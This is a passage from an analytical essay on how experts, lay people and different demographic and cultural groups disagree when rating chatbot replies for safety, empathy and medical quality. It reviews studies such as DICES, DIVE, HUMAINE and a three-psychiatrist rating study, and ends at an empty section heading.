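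Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, also asked everyone the same questions, and their groups did disagree. They used 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to offer support. Three communication experts, a pool of crowdworkers and the model Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the support on 21 questions from four rating schemes. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is read like alpha and counts large differences more heavily than small ones.

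The median kappa was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but 0.33 matches its detailed results.) The crowd also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

One supporter replied, "we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treated the other person's trouble as something everybody has. Of the four crowdworkers who commented on the remark, one agreed with the experts, while the others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding. In one of the four sets of conversations, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the replies that the experts found dismissive.

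Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers may give credit for good intentions or may put in less effort. The experts' judgements also call for caution. All three co-wrote the paper and one trained with another, so some of their agreement may come from a shared school of thought. Gemini's prompt contained the paper's own account of empathic communication and three examples with expert scores, so its agreement with the experts isn't independent evidence that they were right. The experts also agreed much more about visible behaviour, such as whether a supporter explored the other person's experiences (0.76), than about whether a reply communicated understanding (0.29). Psychiatrists also disagree among themselves.

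For 50 of the conversations, Kumar and colleagues could compare the experts' and the crowd's ratings with those of the people who had asked for support, who had rated how the replies made them feel. On the six questions that allowed this comparison, median agreement with the support seekers was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. These questions asked raters to predict a reaction, such as whether the person would feel understood, and the person concerned is the obvious authority on that. At first sight, the experts were worse at this task than the crowd.

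But the people seeking support may have rated generously out of politeness, as Kumar and colleagues point out, and the crowd rated generously too. A weighted kappa rises when two groups have similar average scores, so two generous groups can appear to agree even if neither is good at identifying the most helpful replies. Comparing how each group ranked the replies would be a fairer test.

### Errors, usability or different aims

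Suppose a psychiatrist and a patient disagree about the chatbot's reply on stopping sertraline. The psychiatrist may have noticed that it leaves out the risk of the depression returning, which the patient didn't know to look for. Or the patient may have noticed that "wait until a doctor has agreed a plan" is little use to someone who can't get an appointment. Or they may understand the reply and its likely effects equally well, but the patient cares more about getting off the drug. An evaluator should respond differently to each of these explanations, and the studies support some better than others.

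Fairly good evidence suggests that experts see errors that others miss. The dietitians wrote criteria about unsafe diets and the lay users wrote none. In Barone and colleagues' data, patients trusted answers that experts considered inaccurate, though the panel was small, so this evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. Afolabi and colleagues found that lay trust rose with physicians' accuracy scores for Gemini's replies (0.47) but was unrelated to them for ChatGPT's (0.03), so trust looks like an unreliable substitute for checking accuracy. Wang and colleagues' results also fit, since the two groups agreed when there were few dangerous errors to find.

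However, evaluators need expertise suited to the kind of error they are looking for. *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026) evaluated a chatbot that gives lifestyle advice based on a user's health diary. Nineteen users and six experts were mostly positive about its advice. Two developers then compared 66 of the chatbot's claims with the diaries and found that about one in five didn't match. Neither the users' nor the experts' ratings had indicated a problem on this scale. A medical qualification doesn't help much in spotting that the chatbot has invented a pattern in somebody's diary.

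Evidence also supports the idea that users know whether they can understand and act on an answer. The same chatbot told one user to seek help from friends and family, but this person found social activities tiring and wanted to avoid them. The advice might look sensible to any expert who didn't know that. The lay users in Szymanski and colleagues' study asked whether food suggestions fitted their budget, which is just as hard for an outsider to judge.

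But lay raters judge usability well mainly for people like themselves. The experts who assessed the diary chatbot remarked 22 times that its Dutch was too difficult for readers with basic Dutch, while the users found it easy to follow. *COACH meets QUORUM* suggests that these users may have been better educated than the readers the experts had in mind. The other studies have the same weakness. Nine of Szymanski and colleagues' ten lay users had a degree, and Afolabi and colleagues' lay raters were students or graduates with an average age of about 25. A clinician who sees all sorts of patients may know more than these raters about what the public can understand.

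The evidence is weakest for the claim that experts and lay people want different things. Wang and colleagues found that the two groups agreed. In the empathy study they disagreed, but effort, training and different definitions of empathy could explain that without a difference in values. The most suggestive evidence is a pair of criteria for the weight-loss request. A dietitian wanted the answer to leave out specific diets such as ketogenic ones, and a lay user wanted more explanation of which diets help people lose weight and which help build muscle. It would be hard to write one answer that satisfied both. But the lay user might have changed their mind after hearing why the dietitian objected, which would mean they disagreed because they had different information. None of these studies gave lay raters the experts' reasons and then asked them to rate again.

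I think most of the known gap between experts and lay people comes from differences in what they know. Better studies could change my view, because few so far have compared the two groups on questions where their aims would clash, such as how much risk is acceptable for the sake of a patient's independence.

### Should experts simply overrule?

If experts and lay people differ mostly in knowledge, there is an obvious case for letting experts overrule everyone else, because lay ratings can reward confident mistakes. A chatbot tuned to win lay trust might end up persuasive and wrong. Experts can rate clarity as well as accuracy, so a second group of raters may seem an unnecessary expense. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes counselling, had three clinicians rate each response for clarity, actionability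 and empathy as well as clinical accuracy and adherence to guidelines. The dietitians' many criteria about clarity lend some support to using experts for both.

The usual reply is that usability is part of quality, because medical advice does no good if the patient can't understand it or carry it out. Barone and colleagues found that experts gave physician-written answers from official health websites a perfect 5 for accuracy, style and precision, while patients gave them 2.1 for comprehensibility and 2.5 for trust. An evaluation that used only the experts' scores could not have measured any improvement on these answers. The experts weren't asked about comprehensibility, so a defender of expert judgement could fairly say that the fault lay in the questions. But anyone who says this accepts that usability belongs in the rubric, and the only remaining question is who should rate it.

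I think it makes sense for experts to overrule lay people on some criteria but not on others. If a pharmacist shows that a dose is wrong, the answer should fail however many patients liked it. But an answer's clarity depends on whether its readers understood it, which a clinician's rating can only predict.

A reply that lay people rate as easy to understand may still be incomplete. In Afolabi and colleagues' experiment, lay people found Gemini's replies the easiest to understand, and physicians found them the least complete. Leaving things out makes a reply easier to read, and a lay reader often can't tell what is missing. A better test would be to ask lay raters what they would do next after reading the reply, and then ask a clinician whether that would be safe.

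Even if both groups rated perfectly, the evaluator would still have to decide how much each criterion counts. If each model's score in the table above is a weighted average of medical accuracy and ease of understanding, ChatGPT comes first when ease gets less than about 59% of the weight, and Gemini comes first when it gets more. Physicians and patients can describe how incomplete or confusing answers might harm a patient, but that knowledge doesn't determine the weights. Whether different raters produce different winners in practice is a separate question, which researchers have studied with MultiPref, a dataset of preferences from both experts and crowdworkers.

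## How much do ratings differ between countries and social groups?

Many of the lay raters in those medical studies were students or graduates, and lay people also differ among themselves. A rater's country, age, gender, ethnicity or politics could affect what they consider safe or helpful. To find out whether these factors matter, researchers need many people from each group to rate the same items. With the usual three to five raters per item, they can't distinguish differences between groups from differences between individuals.

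### Many raters for every conversation

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety ratings on this scale for 1,340 short conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. A pool of 173 raters in India and the US gave 990 of them 60 to 70 ratings each. The other 350 make up DICES-350, where the crowd's majority often disagreed with the experts. All of its raters lived in the US.

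For DICES-350, the team aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic groups. Excluding people flagged for poor work, they had 104 raters, with 21 to 25 from each ethnic group and 13 who were multiracial. The ages were less balanced, with 49 raters in Gen Z, the youngest band.

The whole dataset contains over 2.5 million ratings from about 115,000 readings of conversations. Raters answered a long list of questions about each conversation, on matters such as harmful content, bias and misinformation, and every answer counts as a rating. If a rater answered "yes" to even one safety question, the team counted that person's verdict on the conversation as "unsafe".

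In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed the ratings with a multilevel model, a regression that estimates the effects of characteristics such as ethnicity while allowing for some raters being stricter and some conversations being worse. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but combinations of the two did. South Asian women were less likely than White men or women to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women's odds of calling one unsafe were about half those of White men. A simple comparison of women with men would have averaged these opposite effects together.

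Some of these estimates are uncertain. The model had no term for country, although the pool included people in India, so the South Asian effect may partly reflect a difference between countries. Only ten raters were Indigenous. Those among them with no more than a high-school education appeared 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe, but the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71. The paper also reports a strong effect of age but gives contradictory accounts of its direction. The model with combinations predicted ratings only about as well as a simpler one that added separate effects.

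The clearest example is a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The history of lynching makes chance an unlikely explanation, although with groups this small, chance could produce such a gap on a handful of the 350 conversations, and Homan and colleagues picked this one as an illustration. This is an item-by-group difference, a disagreement between groups that changes from item to item. It could be large on this conversation even if Black and White raters were equally strict on average.

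### Age and the choice between chatbots

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a much larger project in which 23,404 participants in the UK and US compared 28 models, two at a time. The participants came from 22 demographic strata, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within each country. They chose a topic and wrote at least three messages, each of which went to both models. They then picked a winner or declared a tie on four qualities and overall.

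To turn these votes into scores, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI system one quality score from pairwise votes. Their version allows for ties and adjusts each model's score for the rater's groups. Model A's advantage over model B is

η = (score of A − score of B) + (group adjustment for A − group adjustment for B) ÷ √3

Each group adjustment is the sum of three parts, one each for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The probabilities that A wins, the two tie, or B wins are in the ratio e^η : ν : e^−η, where ν is larger for qualities on which raters often declare a tie.

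Model rankings differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Some of these differences in rank mean little, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores.

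Older people also declared more ties. For the overall winner, the share of ties rose from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest. On task performance and reasoning it rose from 32% to 39%, but on communication style it stayed between 17% and 20%. On trust, ethics and safety, the share across all ages was 65%. Most of the conversations were probably too ordinary to reveal a difference in safety, so HUMAINE can't show whether age groups disagree about it.

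The age effect may also reflect what people asked about. Participants chose their own topics, and if a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old asked for different kinds of help, they could have preferred different models while applying the same standards. Because the formula is a sum, it also can't capture effects that appear only in combination, like those in DICES, and gender wasn't among the characteristics. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in the finding that demographic sampling matters.

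### Harmful images and cultural zones

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, directly tested combinations of gender, age band and ethnicity, using AI-generated images. Their dataset, DIVE, has 1,000 prompt-image pairs and 637 raters spread evenly over 30 of these combinations. Most pairs were rated by 20 to 30 people, who used a five-point scale to score first how harmful they found the image themselves and then how harmful they thought others would find it.

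The table gives the probability that a rater from the first group scores an image as more harmful than a rater from the second group does, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Gen Z and Gen X or older | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but the age difference is too small to matter in practice. Age mattered most in HUMAINE, however, so the characteristic that divides people evidently depends on the task. The gaps also narrowed when raters had to think about other people's reactions, which suggests that the wording of a question can reduce differences between groups.

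Rastogi and colleagues then simulated small rater pools by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. They counted the images that the group would usually flag and the others would usually pass. For Black, Latinx and South Asian raters, there were between 24 and 28 such images among the 450 chosen for possible bias, or about 6%. The rate for ordinary images is probably lower, because the team had favoured images on which trained safety raters disagreed.

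All of DIVE's raters answered through one recruitment platform, and most came from the UK or US. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) cover a wider range of countries in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that gave both the demographics and the country of their raters, and found eight, including DICES and DIVE. (Community Alignment covers five countries, but it records which replies people like rather than safety ratings.) They grouped the raters' countries into cultural zones based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The zones aren't strictly geographical. The Philippines, for example, is in the Latin American zone.

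In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural zone helped predict their ratings. On average, it accounted for about 5% of the variation in strictness between raters, and age, gender and ethnicity together accounted for about the same. Yet Saakyan and colleagues also estimate that, for about 10% of the items, a culturally narrow pool of raters would probably choose the label "safe" even though people from another cultural zone would find the item unsafe.

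Some pairs of countries differ less. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender. They don't list country among the significant predictors of the ratings. Other characteristics did predict ratings, but each only for some qualities. Men found the replies less toxic than women did, people in their fifties found them less helpful than young adults did, and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than White participants did. Each reply had only about three raters, too few to show which replies divided the groups.

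### Can a rater's group predict their ratings?

If groups judge differently, knowing a rater's group should help predict their ratings. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this with 111,780 toxicity ratings of online comments by 5,002 people in the US. They trained a language model with a separate output layer for each rater to learn that person's habits. They then added layers shared by everyone in a group, such as all women or everyone aged 25 to 34. As a control, they trained the same model with people assigned to groups at random.

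Using the real groups did not significantly improve the predictions. On an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, predictions for women scored 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random groups. For men, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. Age, education and sexual orientation gave no significant improvement either.

However, the model had already learned from each rater's past answers. If a woman's earlier ratings show that she is strict about insults, knowing her gender may not improve predictions of her later ratings. The experiment showed that knowing a rater's group helps little when their past answers are available, but it did not settle whether it helps without those answers.

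*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether demographic information helps a model predict how individual people will rate something. The study trained Llama 3, a language model from Meta, on five tasks, including the safety ratings in DICES-350, and gave it each rater's age, gender, race and education. This information improved predictions slightly for people whose other ratings were in the training data, though an identification number for each rater improved them much more. The gain from demographic information was negligible for people who had no ratings in the training data.

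The small gain for familiar raters was misleading because it came mostly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data, so the description identified them individually. For people who shared a common profile, the description gave no consistent benefit. This is strong evidence against using a demographic description to predict one person's ratings, but weaker evidence that groups don't differ, because a model may need far more than the 104 people in DICES-350 to learn a modest group pattern.

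*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with other data. Demographics substantially improved predictions of a rater's answers only on a survey of political opinion, where party affiliation was informative. The paper suggests that a sample of the rater's past answers works better, since it helped on all four large datasets. So did a short description of the rater's values, which a language model had inferred from those answers.

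They also sorted DICES raters by these inferred values. Two clusters kept 60% of the predictive information in the raters' past answers, and both were more useful than the best demographic grouping of comparable size. DICES raters therefore seem to form groups with different views on safety, but these groups cut across age, gender and ethnicity.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts for harm. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%. The 2.3% figure understates how much traits account for disagreement between raters, because much of the total variation comes from some prompts being worse than others, which raters' traits cannot explain.

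Raters' attitudes to the particular item can look like even better predictors. In *Who and What?* (2026), the only rater characteristics that consistently helped explain toxicity ratings were whether people were fine with seeing a post and whether they wanted it removed. These are close to being toxicity ratings themselves, so they don't reveal much about why people disagree.

The 2025 paper by Orlikowski and colleagues also cites contrary evidence. An earlier study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found demographics more useful than raters' identification numbers for predicting ratings. In other work, group differences were strongest when the text concerned the raters' own group, as when LGBTQ people judged homophobic comments. General collections of toxic posts or rude emails contain few such cases, so a method tested on them could easily miss the effect.

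### How a reliable gap can say little about one person

Suppose that 45% of people under 35 and 55% of people over 55 would call the chatbot's reply about sertraline unsafe. If researchers ask 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the gap is about 2.2 percentage points. The 10-point gap is more than four times that, so a repeat of the survey would almost certainly also find that older people are more likely to call the reply unsafe.

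The best guess of one person's answer from their age alone, "safe" for a younger person and "unsafe" for an older one, would be right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Age explains only 1% of the variation in answers. Concluding that a particular 60-year-old must find the reply unsafe would be an example of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), which derives safety rules for each demographic group in DICES, gives the same warning about its own results.

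This small gap can decide a label. By majority vote, a panel of 1,000 younger people would almost always label this reply safe, and a panel of 1,000 older people would almost always label it unsafe. With panels of five, the chance of an "unsafe" label would be 41% for the younger group and 59% for the older one. If 85% of younger people and 95% of older people had called the reply unsafe, the gap would have been just as wide, but nearly every panel from either group would have labelled the reply unsafe.

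This helps reconcile the two sides of the debate. The 5% that Saakyan and colleagues found is how much stricter some groups are overall, while their 10% is the share of items on which a missing group could change the label. Both figures can be right if most items divide groups very little and a few divide them sharply. But the models in *Beyond Demographics* received both the text and the rater's characteristics, so they could have learned which texts divide which groups, and they didn't. Sharp divisions are probably either rare in those datasets or too specific to individual texts for a model to learn from the available ratings.

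Averages can also hide differences between groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness, with the same average in both groups. The men all chose the middle of the scale or one step below it, while two of the women found the comment entirely inoffensive and another found it very offensive. Eight ratings are too few to establish a pattern, but comparing averages would miss a split like this in a larger sample too.

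### What a demographically balanced pool can secure

The lynching conversation illustrates the effect of balancing the rater pool. Suppose each White rater has a 36% chance of calling it unsafe and each Black rater a 70% chance, as in DICES. A majority of five White raters would then label it unsafe about 25% of the time, compared with about 84% for five Black raters. A team that recruits only White raters will probably miss the problem and have no way of noticing.

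Replacing one of the five White raters with a Black rater raises the chance of an "unsafe" label only to about 36%. The new rater may not object to the conversation, and the other four will often outvote them if they do. Including a single rater from each group therefore has little effect on the label. To find out what a group thinks of an item, evaluators need ratings from several of its members and have to examine them separately before combining them with everyone else's.

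Balancing a rater pool on every combination of characteristics soon becomes expensive. DIVE needed 30 groups to cover two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Five ratings from every group on every image would have required 150,000 ratings, nearly five times the roughly 32,000 that Rastogi and colleagues analysed. Adding education or country would multiply the total again. It makes more sense to balance the pool on the few characteristics likely to matter for the task, such as age for general chatbot preferences or ethnicity for racist content, and to spend the remaining money on more raters per group.

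A demographically balanced pool of raters may not hold a balanced range of values. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within six groups, including liberals, conservatives, and Black and White participants, and found alphas between 0.33 and 0.44, far below the conventional minimum of 0.67. Ten women chosen to represent women could easily all come from one of the two camps in DICES. Evaluators who want both camps have to select for them directly, for instance by asking candidates to rate a few trial items first. They still need demographic sampling as well, because a pool chosen only by trial ratings could leave out a whole country or ethnic group, including people whose lived experience might give them a special claim to be heard.

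## When raters disagree, is it error or a difference in values?

Two of the five people who rated the sertraline reply said that the advice wasn't appropriate. They may care more than the other three about a patient's freedom to stop taking a drug, or they may have skipped the last sentence of the reply. An evaluator can't tell which from the votes alone, and so may count a reading error as an opinion or discard an opinion as an error.

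### Five reasons for a split vote

Disagreement has at least five sources, and they call for different remedies.

| Source | How it could split the vote on the sertraline reply | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater clicks before reading the part about the doctor's plan | Asking the same rater again |
| Ambiguous item | "I would like to stop" could be a question or an announcement | Rewriting the message |
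| Missing context | One rater imagines a patient with several past relapses, another a patient with none | Adding the patient's history |
| Different readings of the criterion | "Appropriate" means medically safe to one rater and useful to another | Defining the criterion |
| Different values | Raters expect the same effects but accept different risks of relapse for the sake of independence | Perhaps nothing |

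Other researchers divide the causes differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an earlier scheme with four causes: sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) includes a category called identity, for cases where a rating is only good if the rater belongs to the right population. For example, a healthy volunteer's guess about how a patient would feel has this problem even if the volunteer is careful. The same paper recommends clearer instructions for subjectivity as well as for ambiguity. That makes sense if the evaluator wants everyone to apply one standard, but it can also mean telling raters on one side to leave their opinions out of their ratings.

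An unclear task can be mistaken for an unclear item. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "Berlin decided", where a rater could label Berlin as a place or as an organisation. Everyone understands the sentence, and raters differ only because nobody has told them how to label a city that stands for a government. With a slur, however, raters may need to know who wrote it, since members of the targeted group sometimes reclaim such words. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) points out that raters who lack context supply their own. One may read a comment as a reply to an earlier insult, while another reads it alone.

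Physicians had separately tagged some HealthBench prompts for the kind of uncertainty they contained, and Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often the raters disagreed on each kind. The rate was 28.0% where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, but 13.4% where medicine itself had no settled answer, almost the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. However, the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it had some other cause.

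### From noise to perspectivism

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a statistical method that treats disagreement as noise. It estimates one true label for each item together with each rater's reliability, and later crowdsourcing methods built on it. By 2015 Aroyo and Welty were arguing that disagreement also comes from unclear content and vague guidelines.

Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, extended this argument from training data to the testing of models. They pointed out that many items have more than one correct answer, and that raters disagree even when only one answer is correct. They objected to "fixing" datasets by minimising disagreement, and wanted researchers to find out whether the disagreement came from the rater, the data or the context. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write that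 perspectivism has since broadened, and now ranges from publishing separate ratings to building models that learn from disagreement. They distinguish it from pluralistic alignment, which concerns how a model should behave when people's preferences differ.

Perspectivists can still treat some ratings as errors. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error if the rater gave it for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness, a misunderstood instruction or a faulty interface, and treats the rest as genuine variation. The paper cites an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of preferences between chatbot replies. Raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements looked like pure error. This definition of error is hard to apply because most datasets don't record raters' reasons.

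### Separating the parts of a rating

Even without reasons, a well-designed rating study can narrow down the causes. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = item + group strictness + item-by-group difference + individual rater effect + error

The item part is how good raters in general think the reply is. Group strictness is how far a group, such as patients, scores all replies above or below the average. The item-by-group difference is any extra liking or dislike that group has for this particular reply. The individual rater effect is how one patient consistently differs from other patients. Error is whatever would change if the same person rated the same reply again.

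*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar sum from survey research, without the groups. Someone who watched three hours of television a day last week might say two hours when first asked and four the next time. The average answer reflects the true value, and the scatter reflects error. For tasks that allow several valid interpretations, the paper also gives a version in which each rater has their own true answer.

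Three features of a study's design make it possible to estimate the parts:

- **Shared items.** If patients rate one set of replies and psychiatrists another, a lower average from the patients could mean that they are stricter or that their replies were worse.
- **Several raters per group.** With one patient and one psychiatrist, nobody can tell a difference between patients and psychiatrists from a difference between these two people.
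- **Repeated ratings.** Unless some raters see the same reply twice, far enough apart to have forgotten their first score, a lasting personal opinion looks the same as a slip.

Only some of the parts affect which reply is rated higher. Suppose one reply tells the sertraline patient to wait for a doctor's plan, and another explains how people usually reduce the dose and leaves the decision to the patient. The numbers in this table are invented.

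| Raters | "Wait for a plan" | "Here is how people reduce the dose" |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | 4 | 3 |
| Patients who are one point stricter | 3 | 2 |
| Patients who are one point stricter and also like the second reply two points more | 3 | 4 |

Strictness alone lowers both scores by the same amount, so the patients in the second row still prefer the first reply. The patients in the third row prefer the second reply because of an item-by-group difference. Error and individual effects can also reverse a comparison by chance, but they average out as more people from each group rate the replies. An item-by-group difference remains in a larger sample and can be estimated more precisely.

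Strictness still matters when a score has to reach a pass mark. If the pass mark is 3, the psychiatrists pass both replies, but the patients in the middle row fail the second one.

An incomplete design leaves most of the variation in HealthBench's labels unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation to physicians' leniency and 15.8% to the criteria. They interpret the remaining 81.8% as physicians' reactions to particular cases mixed with passing inconsistency. But their model had no term for the individual case, so the remainder must also include real differences in how well the replies met the criteria. With 77% of labels positive, two labels drawn at random would differ about 35% of the time, but the physicians differed on only 22.5% of cases. By that comparison, roughly a third of all the variation comes from differences between cases and criteria that physicians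 agree about.

No physician rated the same case twice, so the data can't separate considered opinions from slips. Slips could be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had once classed as atypia, a borderline finding, and reached the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, argue that one set of expert disagreements came from differences in values. They wrote mental-health messages that varied in severity and in how openly the person described the problem. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, giving 360 replies. Three psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rubric and discussing practice ratings. Each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on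 eight factors, without knowing which model had written it, and then gave a 45- to 60-minute interview.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) was low for every factor. By the convention that Jafari and colleagues follow, anything below 0.40 is poor.

| Factor | ICC | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
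| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The boundaries factor covers whether a reply makes clear what a chatbot can't do and when the user needs professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2 on this factor, while Rater A used only 3, 4 and 5.

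Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the three scores for a reply typically lay from their average. The distance was largest for replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts (both 0.60 points), followed by self-harm (0.57) and delusions (0.56), and smallest for replies about ADHD (0.46). The researchers suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different levels of risk and disagree about how directive a chatbot should be in a crisis.

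In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would drive them away. Rater C stressed cultural context. Rater C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional, while Rater A was satisfied if the reply didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three approaches are defensible clinical philosophies, that better calibration wouldn't remove the disagreement, and that an average of the three scores doesn't represent any rater's judgement.

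### How much of it was about values?

The conclusion is strongest for boundaries. Rater C's stated rule fits the scores closely, though an explanation given afterwards may be a rationalisation. Rater C was surprised by how few replies included the reminder, and a strict rater who wanted one would have given nearly every reply a low score. Rater C's scores on the other factors look quite different, which makes careless clicking a less likely explanation for the long run of 2s.

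However, the rubric may have caused some of this disagreement. A "2" meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a "4" required a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A reply that recommended a doctor, offered no diagnosis and never mentioned being an AI fitted neither description. Rater C based the score on the disclaimer and Rater A on the referral. Their values probably influenced those choices, but a rubric that scored disclaimers and referrals separately might have left them much less to decide.

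The disagreement about boundaries was also mostly about strictness. The ICC for this factor was slightly positive, so the raters' scores had a weak tendency to rise and fall together. Krippendorff's alpha was negative (−0.203) because the raters used different parts of the scale throughout. Jafari and colleagues instead take the negative alpha to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. By a rough calculation from the published averages and agreement figures, differences in overall strictness account for about 70% of the variation in boundaries scores.

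Rater C gave all but 28 replies a 2 on boundaries, and so had little influence on which reply looked better. With a pass mark of 3, however, Rater A would have passed every reply and Rater C would have failed at least 92%. The raters' scores were somewhat further apart for GPT-5 (0.92 points from their average) than for Grok-4 (0.76), so the difference between raters may also depend partly on the reply being scored.

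The evidence about harm is weaker because the paper describes the harm scales in two opposite ways. In the rubric, a severity score of 5 means no foreseeable harm and a 1 means death or irreversible harm is likely. The likelihood scale runs in the same direction. But the analysis treats higher scores as more harm. It therefore presents Rater C, who had the highest averages, as finding the replies both more dangerous and less adequate than the other raters did, and calls this a coherent clinical outlook.

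The psychiatrists almost certainly scored in the direction the rubric sets. They saw its full wording beside every reply, and if a 5 had meant maximum harm, their averages of 3.9 to 4.8 would mean they thought a typical reply from a leading chatbot could kill someone. With the scores read in the rubric's direction, Rater C saw the least danger and Rater B the most, with Rater A, the "safety-first" psychiatrist, in between. Rater C could still hold a coherent view, that the replies were safe but didn't disclose enough, but that isn't the view the paper describes. If the interviews can seem to explain the scores in either direction, they are weak evidence for either explanation.

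The low ICCs for harm may also come partly from scores clustering at the top of the scale. Rater C's likelihood ratings averaged 4.78, so at least 78% of them must have been 5s. Clustering could also explain the contrast between suicide and ADHD, since raters would have had less to disagree about if nearly all the ADHD replies were harmless. The gap between the two topics was statistically significant but only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, with 36 replies on each topic.

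The study had three raters, each of whom described a different approach, so it can't show that psychiatrists with a cultural orientation generally rate as Rater C did. Jafari and colleagues accept this and present the study as proof that such disagreement can exist, not as an estimate of how common it is. They also acknowledge that no rater rated the same reply twice, so the study has no measure of error.

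Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, did ask experts to rate again. The nine experts in their study, from NLP research and the IT industry, had scored business proposals for qualities such as innovativeness and market size. About three months later, only 37.5% of the re-rated scores were the same. Another 37.5% had gone up by a point and 25% had gone down by one. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores were re-rated, and these percentages would fit a sample of just eight. If psychiatrists' ratings drift by similar amounts, drift could easily explain a typical disagreement of half a point on harm or relevance. The difference on boundaries is too large and too consistent for drift to explain.

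Lin and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about interviews. They tried to make a language model imitate each expert, once with only the expert's background and once with the expert's stated criteria as well. Adding the criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven experts and more accurate for one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts can't put all of their judgement into words, and that criteria written down later may be rationalisations. But the model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and dated, and may have used the criteria poorly.

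### When clinicians do agree

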